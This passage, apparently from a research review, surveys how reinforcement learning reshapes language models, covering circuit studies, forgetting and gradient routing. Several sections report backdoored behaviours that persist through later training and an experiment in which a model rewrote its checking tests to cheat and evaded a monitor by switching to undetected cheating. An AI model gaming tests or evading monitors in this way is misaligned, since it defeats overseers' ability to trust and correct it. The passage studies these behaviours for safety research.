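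Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured connections between whole blocks of a transformer. A block's output O becomes part of the input H to every later block. The importance of such a connection is roughly how much worse the model would predict its own answer without it:

$$I(O, H) \approx -\nabla_H L \cdot O$$

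L is the loss, which is larger when the model gives its own words a lower probability. The formula uses a gradient to estimate the effect of removing a connection, so the researchers could score all the connections at once. They compared four pairs of models with about seven billion weights, using only mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly at similar length. The table gives results for GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, measured over the first half of an average-length answer. Variety is the entropy of the connection strengths, and dominance is their kurtosis, which is high when a few connections are far stronger than the rest.

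| Starting model | Training | Average strength | Variety | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.137 to 0.323 | 402 to 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.169 to 0.266 | 316 to 218 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.114 to 0.128 | 781 to 673 |

A fourth pair, also trained with GRPO, showed the same pattern as the first two in shorter excerpts. The researchers attribute DPO's weaker effect to its fixed data, because a model that keeps sampling new answers can explore and reinforce little-used pathways. But only one pair used DPO, so the difference could also come from that model or its training data.

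Influence became less concentrated in these measurements, whereas a rich-get-richer process, such as the one in Geodesic's toy model, should concentrate it in connections that are already strong. This doesn't rule out selective strengthening, because a connection between two blocks carries many features at once, and a few could grow while the connection's total strength changes little. The measurements cover only mathematics, so they can't show whether the same connections gained strength in other tasks.

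*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of the same model trained on the same data, one with supervised learning and one with reinforcement learning. The comparison used a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that describes several models' activity with one shared list of features. Both trained copies shared most of their features with the original model. Supervised training quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the features less and more gradually. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% before training, 19.6% after supervised training and 50.5% after reinforcement learning.

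To find out what caused such gains, Shi and colleagues looked at questions that only the model trained with reinforcement learning answered correctly. They selected features that were, in every task, more active in this model than in the original. Disabling these features made the trained model worse. Amplifying them made the original model better, so it could already use them. But the researchers searched only for features whose activity had risen, so they could not find useful features that training had weakened.

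Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model, the version from before any such training. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories according to its internal activity. A category might be checking a result or setting a subgoal.
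2. For each category, they trained a direction that brings out this behaviour when added to the base model's activity.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add.

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on mathematics tests, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It closed about 11% of the gap for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. Differences in data may account for part of the contrast, because all four models trained with reinforcement learning came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and the imitation-trained models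 came from another. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model to run alongside it and choose when to steer, which may itself take considerable skill.

If Venhoff and colleagues are right, a model that learns to check its result after a long calculation has a new or stronger connection between finishing the calculation and starting to check, like the link from the food unit to eating in the earlier example. The model may be no better at checking than before, so "strengthening" is a slightly misleading word for the change.

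### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Results from ProRL, a 2025 project by the chip maker Nvidia, suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than change when a model uses its existing mechanisms. Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the base model never found a correct solution however many attempts the researchers sampled. Zhu and colleagues report that training had changed 62% to 64% of the weights in two versions of the ProRL model, compared with 46% to 55% in three other runs from the same starting model.

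By contrast, Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Cai and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning makes a correct first attempt more likely without directly improving a model's ability to reason. This is consistent with the earlier result that models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts after reinforcement learning.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then succeeds in about one attempt in 170,000, so a test with a few hundred attempts would almost certainly find no solution. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, 35% of attempts succeed. The model now solves a problem it almost never solved before, using steps it could already do. ProRL's results show that whole solutions can be new, which is consistent with training strengthening existing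 steps.

Reinforcement learning can also create abilities from scratch, as it did in game-playing programs that started with random weights and came to play better than any human. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens in language models at the amounts of training that developers use. A pretrained model usually has many useful behaviors that it produces unreliably, and making them more reliable increases reward sooner than developing new ones.

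The starting model can also determine whether training finds a good method at all. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which training gets stuck on reasoning that only sometimes works. In a simplified version, a model answers each question in two steps and uses method A with probability p at each step, and method B otherwise. Using A twice always earns a reward of 1, using B twice earns it on half of the questions, and mixing the methods earns nothing. The expected reward and its slope are

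$$R(p) = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2, \qquad R'(p) = 3p - 1$$

If p starts above 1/3, training raises it until the model always uses A. If it starts below 1/3, training lowers it until the model always uses B and is right only half the time.

### Shards as clusters of updates

Pope and Turner define a shard as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Testing a claim about shards would require measuring both the computations and the similarity of the events. Drori proposes a way to do this in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. Researchers would record how the weights change at each update during reinforcement learning, then train a sparse autoencoder on these changes. The autoencoder would represent each update as a sum of a few recurring directions in the space of weights. Each direction would be a shard, and two updates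 would count as similar if they shared a direction.

The main obstacle is the size of each update, which has as many entries as the model has weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, storing 1,000 updates at two bytes per entry would take three terabytes. Drori suggests recording only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning so that it needs only the latest updates. Drori reports no experiment and ends the post by suggesting that someone try one.

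There may also be no small set of directions that describes the updates well. Drori hopes there is one, partly because Mukherjee and colleagues found that few weights changed. That is weak support, since much of this sparsity comes from rounding and an update to few weights can still combine many directions. The dominant directions that Cai and colleagues found are stronger support, but nearly all updates might point the same way. The autoencoder would then find one large shard, whereas shard theory predicts many, each active in its own contexts.

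Clustering would not show what each direction does, or whether the computations it strengthens had helped to earn the reward. The existing comparisons of circuits and features have the same limitation. They can show that a trained model relies on mechanisms from its base model, but not whether those mechanisms helped to earn the reward or were only active at the time and gained influence anyway. The test suggested earlier for the persona feature, which measures a feature's contribution to the rewarded answers before training, could distinguish these cases. If features that were equally active but contributed nothing gained as much influence as the ones that contributed, the cause claim would be false.

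## Do computations that stay inactive during training survive it unchanged?

If an update reinforces only active computations, it should leave inactive ones unchanged. This would matter for safety, because a model may have an unwanted disposition that nothing in its training brings out. The disposition would never lower the model's reward, so training would not correct it. Good dispositions and old skills would also survive training that did not activate them.

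An inactive ReLU unit gets no gradient, so its own weights change only through weight decay and leftover momentum. But what the unit does when it next fires also depends on the rest of the network, which training may have changed.

### Behaviours that outlast later training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that behaviours tied to a trigger can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Newer results suggest that such behaviours often survive in some form, but seldom intact. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to show an unwanted behaviour only after a particular cue, then trained them on a second behaviour with a different cue. Across 115 experiments, the second training erased about 56% of the original behaviours, although it never targeted them.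 Only 15 survived in full. In other cases, the original behaviour grew weaker or the old cue began to trigger the new behaviour. None survived in full when the two cues were of the same type, as one would expect if similar cues share weights. When the researchers then trained the second behaviour away, nearly all the remaining original behaviours disappeared too, though in a model they examined more closely, they could still detect traces of the old cue in the middle layers.

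These behaviours came from brief fine-tuning, so they may be shallower than what a model learns from its original training text. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) examines traits that arose in normal development. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had not been fine-tuned and gave them only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without later stages such as reinforcement learning. These models scored very similarly to the released ones on refusals, harmful answers, ethical dilemmas, cheating at a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

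One possible explanation is that the later reinforcement learning did not push against these traits. This could be true even if the traits were active throughout training, because a habit can stay the same on average if answers with and without it earn the same reward. Readers of the post suggested other explanations: Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, or the tests might miss what it changes.

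A follow-up by Google DeepMind shows that a model can learn a habit even after the examples where it would come up are removed from the training data. Gemini tends to doubt that the year is 2026. The pretrained Gemini 3 Flash picked up this habit when the researchers trained it on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts, but not when they used answers from the training data of Olmo, an open model. For 734 of the prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the Olmo answers removed the habit, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers don't know which of the remaining answers passed the habit on.

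Evidence is mixed on whether dispositions learned early in training survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affect a model's own behaviour, and that the effect weakens but persists through later training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tried to scale this up. It trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 such documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and factual questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, models trained on good examples still differed in the expected direction from those trained on bad ones, but realistic chat and agent tests showed no consistent difference. These dispositions were presumably seldom active during mathematics problems, yet OpenAI reports that the effects of the bad examples tended to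 disappear over the reasoning training. Some of those effects may never have extended to realistic situations.

### How a silent computation changes

Computations that stay inactive during training can still change. The main evidence is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. An ability that the network doesn't use during training can get worse because it shares weights with abilities that the network does use.

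Suppose an agent chooses between watering plants and cooking. It learned long ago to water the plants in the garden, and it now trains only in the kitchen, where cooking earns a reward of 1. Its logits are

$$\ell_{\text{water}} = v\,(G + H), \qquad \ell_{\text{cook}} = c\,d, \qquad G = \max(0,\; 2d + 2g - 3)$$

Here d is the signal from a tap detector, which starts at 1 in both the garden and the kitchen. The signal g is the output of a garden unit that belongs only to the old skill, and it is 1 in the garden and 0 in the kitchen. The signal h is 1 in the kitchen, where there is a houseplant, and 0 in the garden. The weight v carries both g and h to the "water" logit and starts at 2. The weight c connects the tap detector to the "cook" logit and starts at 0.

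In the garden, G is 1, so the logit of watering is 2 and its probability is 0.881. In the kitchen, the garden unit's total input is −1, so the unit is inactive and its own weights get no gradient. But the agent is just as likely to water the houseplant there, and training it to cook instead changes v, c and the tap detector. H stays fixed for simplicity. The table shows how two rewarded meals at a learning rate of 0.5 affect the agent in the garden, first through each change alone and then through all of them together.

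| Change | Chance of watering in the garden |
|---|---|
| None | 0.881 |
| Input: the tap detector's signal rises from 1 to 1.166 | 0.935 |
| Shared later weight: v falls from 2 to 1.183 | 0.765 |
| Rival: c rises from 0 to 0.817 | 0.765 |
| All three | 0.651 |

The agent has become less likely to water the garden, although the garden unit's own weights have not changed. The stronger tap signal makes the unit fire more strongly, so a silent computation can gain influence as well as lose it. Setting c back to 0 would easily reverse much of the loss, raising the chance of watering to 0.829, because the old skill is mostly intact and a competing one outweighs it.

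A unit that is inactive at first may also become active later in training. After two more rewarded meals, the tap detector's signal exceeds 1.5 and the garden unit starts to fire in the kitchen, so its weights begin to change too. By then, the chance of watering in the garden is 0.359.

According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies consistently found that learning a new task interferes most with an old one when the two are moderately similar. Those studies attributed this to networks reusing features across tasks. Very different tasks share few features, and very similar ones require much the same response, so they interfere less. Jarvis and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes that individual neurons specialise, which does not always happen.

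### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Several studies have found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the models' performance on the new task and hardly changed their benchmark scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the benchmarks. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off.

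The researchers also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. On a scale where 1 means no change from the original model, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In a small image network trained to sort digits into odd and even, and tested on how well it still classified clothing, KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. The sparse weight changes discussed earlier don't explain the difference between methods, because training in a more precise number format removed the sparsity without changing performance.

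A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning might keep KL small. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Of all the policies that always succeed, the closest to the original keeps the two methods in the same proportion, so it uses A 75% of the time. Its distance from the original is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln \frac{1}{\pi_0(\text{correct})} = \ln \frac{1}{0.4} = 0.92$$

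If supervised training uses only examples that follow method B, the model ends up at a distance of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy under certain conditions, including that each round moves the policy almost all the way to its target. With small gradient steps, training can drift further, as in Geodesic's toy model, where the more common of two equally good methods took over.

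The researchers tested this account by training the network on the digit task with correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing predictions. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models, they found that learning from the model's own current answers affected forgetting, but punishing wrong answers did not. They say they cannot explain why a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities. Changes to shared inputs and later layers, as in the garden example, could be one explanation.

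Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also attribute the retention of old knowledge to training on the model's own answers, based on experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most tests. They illustrate how old knowledge survives with a policy that has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When supervised training had moved the second peak into place, the first had lost 0.12 of its overlap with its original target, while reinforcement learning left it largely intact. With a single peak for both, reinforcement learning lost more overlap than supervised training, 0.70 against 0.64. On this account, training on a model's own answers protects old knowledge only if the model can represent that knowledge separately from the new task.

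One of their results fits the KL explanation less well. Supervised training on correct answers written by the original model also caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although the distribution of such answers should be the closest to the original model's. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers moves the model further than is necessary to produce such answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

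### The challenge from better-tuned supervised training

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that training on the model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on old tasks. They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from supervised training, where Llama-3.1-8B learned general knowledge. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, but the model then learned less, even with more passes through the data.

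Joshi and colleagues mostly make comparisons with self-distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a copy that has seen an example solution corrects them. This method was less sensitive to the settings than ordinary supervised training, but it could also cause bad forgetting if the researchers chose settings only for performance on the new task. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) similarly reports that supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if the data are suitable and plentiful.

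Forgetting also depends on the content of the training examples. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Such tokens rarely occur in the model's own answers. Ignoring them during supervised training almost eliminated forgetting, which makes sense because very unlikely tokens produce the largest errors. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Gemma-3-12B forgot much more widely than Qwen3-14B after both were trained on solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. The style of those solutions was presumably closer to Qwen3-14B's own.

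These results suggest that forgetting depends on how much training changes the parts of the network that old abilities share, rather than on the training method itself. Learning from its own answers keeps a model from changing much under a wide range of settings, and careful supervised training can do the same.

### Which silent computations are safe

An inactive computation survives intact if training also leaves unchanged its inputs, the layers that carry its output to the answer, and the computations that compete with it to influence the answer. Even an unselected expert in a mixture-of-experts model may not meet these conditions, because training on other tokens can change the dense layers that supply its inputs, and the router may stop selecting it. Few computations in the dense layers are fully inactive, so what happens to them depends on gradient overlap.

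Reinforcement learning often comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, and it then preserves both good and bad dispositions. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, warn that preserving a model's behaviour can also preserve its biases and unsafe capabilities. More disruptive training doesn't reliably fix this, because it can also damage safeguards. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training and bring back capabilities that earlier training had removed.

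Geodesic proposes testing this more directly by giving a model a trait that it shows only on one kind of task, applying reinforcement learning to another kind, and measuring the trait throughout. If the trait survives, developers would have to find the situations that bring it out and train the model to respond differently in them, as the researchers did when they replaced Gemini's answers about dates.

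## Can training be made to change only chosen parts of a network?

Developers can keep an update from changing chosen weights in a network by blocking the gradient from reaching them. Ordinary training doesn't do this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model only on its final answers also changed the reasoning it wrote before them, partly because the same weights produce both. Measures that separated the reasoning from the answers reduced this effect.

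### Choosing where an example is learned

In the kitchen and garden example, a rewarded meal in the kitchen made the agent more likely to eat in the garden because it raised the food weight. If the training software had set the food weight's gradient to zero for meals in the kitchen, the chance of eating in the garden would have stayed at 0.731. The chance of eating in the kitchen would have risen to 0.781 instead of 0.823, because only one weight would have changed.

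Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned this idea into a general method, which Turner helped to develop. It works as follows:

1. The developer decides which part of the network may learn from which examples, usually by labelling some of the data.
2. The network processes each example in the usual way, with nothing blocked.
3. When the software works backwards from the output, it multiplies the error signals by a mask chosen for that example.
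4. After training, the developer can delete the part that learned from the labelled examples.

With a mask, the formula for the error at a hidden unit j becomes

$$\tilde\delta_j = f'(z_j) \sum_m \alpha_{mj} \, w_{mj} \, \tilde\delta_m$$

where α_mj is the mask's value for the connection from unit j to unit m. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If all of a unit's α values are 0, the example doesn't change the weights into that unit.

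In a first test, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redrew the pictures from those numbers. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. They trained a separate network to redraw all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Without routing, a network trained on only one of these groups could also encode the other group fairly accurately, so digits normally share features.

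The method also worked, though less selectively, in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of text about biological hazards. The researchers repaired much of the damage with brief training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the virology knowledge by training on two hazardous passages. Afterwards, the model's loss was still 0.182 above its original level on hazardous text and 0.032 above it on ordinary text.

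In one reinforcement learning experiment, researchers trained an agent on a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to walk to the diamond, but the training software could detect which of the two it had reached only in some episodes. In those episodes, the update changed only the module of the agent's network that matched the object reached, either the diamond module or the ghost module, and trained a gate to use that module. The remaining episodes used ordinary updates. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module.

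This worked to some extent even when the software could identify only 1% of the squares. At 5%, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information. An agent that was instead penalized for reaching ghosts the software could identify learned to avoid only those ghosts, because its input showed which ones they were. The grid is a very simple test, though, and the method needs a module that still behaves sensibly after the other is removed.

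### Absorption

If developers can label the unwanted examples, they could leave them out of training. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete, because much of the same ability learned from unlabelled examples also ends up in the chosen region. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's internal activity, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension after training also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

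The proposed explanation for absorption has three steps. Training on labelled examples creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features are also active on similar unlabelled examples, where they improve the network's output. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it doesn't learn the same features.

A small network illustrates a further reason. Suppose the logit of an unwanted behaviour starts at about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. Two paths can raise it, one in the chosen region and one in the shared part of the network. Each path multiplies an input of 1 by two weights, and all four weights start at 0.1. Training on labelled examples raises both weights in the chosen path to 1. The network then trains on unlabelled examples of the behaviour until the behaviour's probability reaches 99%, which requires the two paths to add a total of 9.2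 to the logit.

By the product rule, each weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the other weight in its path. The chosen path's weights therefore get gradients ten times as large as the shared path's, and the chosen path still supplies a hundred times as much as the shared one at the end of training. The table compares this case with three variations.

| Training | Supplied by the shared path | Chance of the behaviour after deleting the chosen path |
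|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled examples only | 4.60 | 0.50 |
| Labelled examples first | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Labelled examples first, then equal steps for all four weights | 2.71 | 0.13 |
| Labelled examples first, then the chosen path switched off | 9.20 | 0.99 |

Absorption suggests that active computations receive further credit, but activity alone is not enough. The shared path is active throughout but gets little credit because it has little influence on the output. Adam's rescaling should reduce the extra credit that active computations receive, because it makes the weights' steps more equal in size, as in the third row.

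The last row resembles a method called DEMix, which Cloud and colleagues tested on children's stories. They tried to remove a small model's knowledge of stories about forests and trees. DEMix gives the labelled forest stories their own module, which is inactive on everything else, including unlabelled forest stories. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting forest stories only when every forest story had a label. With gradient routing, the chosen units stay active on unlabelled stories, and deleting those units removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

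### Selective gradient masking

The original masks block the error at a unit, which protects the weights into it. The weights out of it can still change because, by the product rule, their gradients use the errors of the units they feed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, research for Anthropic's fellows programme. Their method, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It also switches off the chosen region on some examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

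The researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the Spanish region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards.

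Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients with the masks turned off. Spanish text changed the Spanish region much more than English text did, which fits the idea that the region attracts credit. But Spanish text changed the rest of the network nearly as much as English text did. They suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size, so a large update to the shared weights may do little to improve the network's Spanish.

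In a more realistic test, researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on general topics. The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to match an ordinary model's knowledge of the subject, as did a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. After a standard method removed the knowledge from a trained model, restoring it took only 50 steps.

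*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to five billion weights, using a separate module for each sensitive subject. In a test where half of the data had no labels, the model with its modules deleted knew as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had used 60% of its computing budget. A model trained without the labelled data knew as much as an ordinary model that had used 85%. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly. They also don't know whether later reinforcement learning would preserve the separation.

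### Keeping cheating out of the final model

Reinforcement learning on language models is closer to the case that shard theory concerns. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to each layer of a pretrained model. They kept the original model fixed during training and deleted one of the new sets afterwards. Both sets were active while the model answered. When a monitor detected cheating in an answer, training updated only the set that would be deleted. Otherwise it updated both.

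In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. Penalising detected cheating taught the model to remove a rule from the test instead, which it did on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the final model cheated on 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a version of the puzzles that did not allow cheating rose from 60% to 79%.

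The most informative control had the same two sets of neurons but let both learn from every answer. With one set deleted after training, the model solved the puzzles just as well but still cheated on about 22% of attempts. So ordinary updates did not confine the cheating to that set, even though that set had room for it.

But this experiment is weak evidence for absorption. The model hardly used the undetected kinds of cheating even before the deletion, probably because the detected kind already earned full reward, so the disposable neurons had little undetected cheating to absorb. The disposable neurons may also have worked like an inoculation prompt, leaving less for the other neurons to learn.

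A supervised experiment rules out the first explanation, because the training data were fixed. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on coding examples, about half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating examples. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with routing never did, while the model given the same training without routing cheated on roughly 80% of them. Routing also did better than training the disposable neurons first and then freezing them, so a fixed inoculation can't explain the whole effect. But the experiment used only one training run per method, and in exploratory tests on small models, gradient sizes did not clearly show absorption.

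Routing has other drawbacks in reinforcement learning. Useful skills can end up in the disposable neurons, because those neurons also learn from honest answers. If the full model learns to cheat every time, it produces no honest answers to reward. The researchers also switched off the disposable neurons during part of training. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six simple environments. They also had to modify Adam, because its rescaling would have partly undone the masking.

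### Training only an existing circuit

Gradient routing controls where a network will learn something. Another approach is to find the circuit that already handles a task and train only that. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched a model's feed-forward layers for a small set of units whose removal corrected wrong answers without spoiling right ones. They then trained only the weights leading into those units, about 1.4% to 1.5% of the weights in these layers.

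On arithmetic word problems, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 80% to 91% and left its average on eight other tests unchanged. Ordinary low-rank training reached 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training 1.44% of the feed-forward rows on medical questions raised accuracy on the questions collected for the repair from 0% to 81%, but the score on the wider medical test stayed at 59%, and the average on the eight unrelated tests fell from 62.4% to 59.8%. Updating very few weights can therefore still change behaviour elsewhere, as gradient overlap implies.

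The study compared its circuits with random ones of the same size by switching them off rather than by training them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared them using supervised training. Training only the 800 weight matrices most important for arithmetic in Mistral-7B worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices. Which matrices mattered most changed during training, especially in the attention layers, so some that the model would have come to rely on were frozen. Choosing the matrices from a circuit found after an unrestricted training run worked much better, but a developer would have to complete that run first. Circuits for factual knowledge changed less, which may explain why other researchers have had more success with this approach.

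Training can also concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a procedure that works in rounds. Each round cuts the connections least important to one behaviour and trains small added matrices to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining connections. The cut is reversed if performance drops too far. Across four simple language tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than the best ones found without training. Only the chosen behaviour became more concentrated, but the training was not confined to the circuit, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by a median of 9% on ordinary text.

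Training with every connection left open did not concentrate the behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks partly concentrated it, but the resulting circuits were 4.7 times larger than those from the full procedure.
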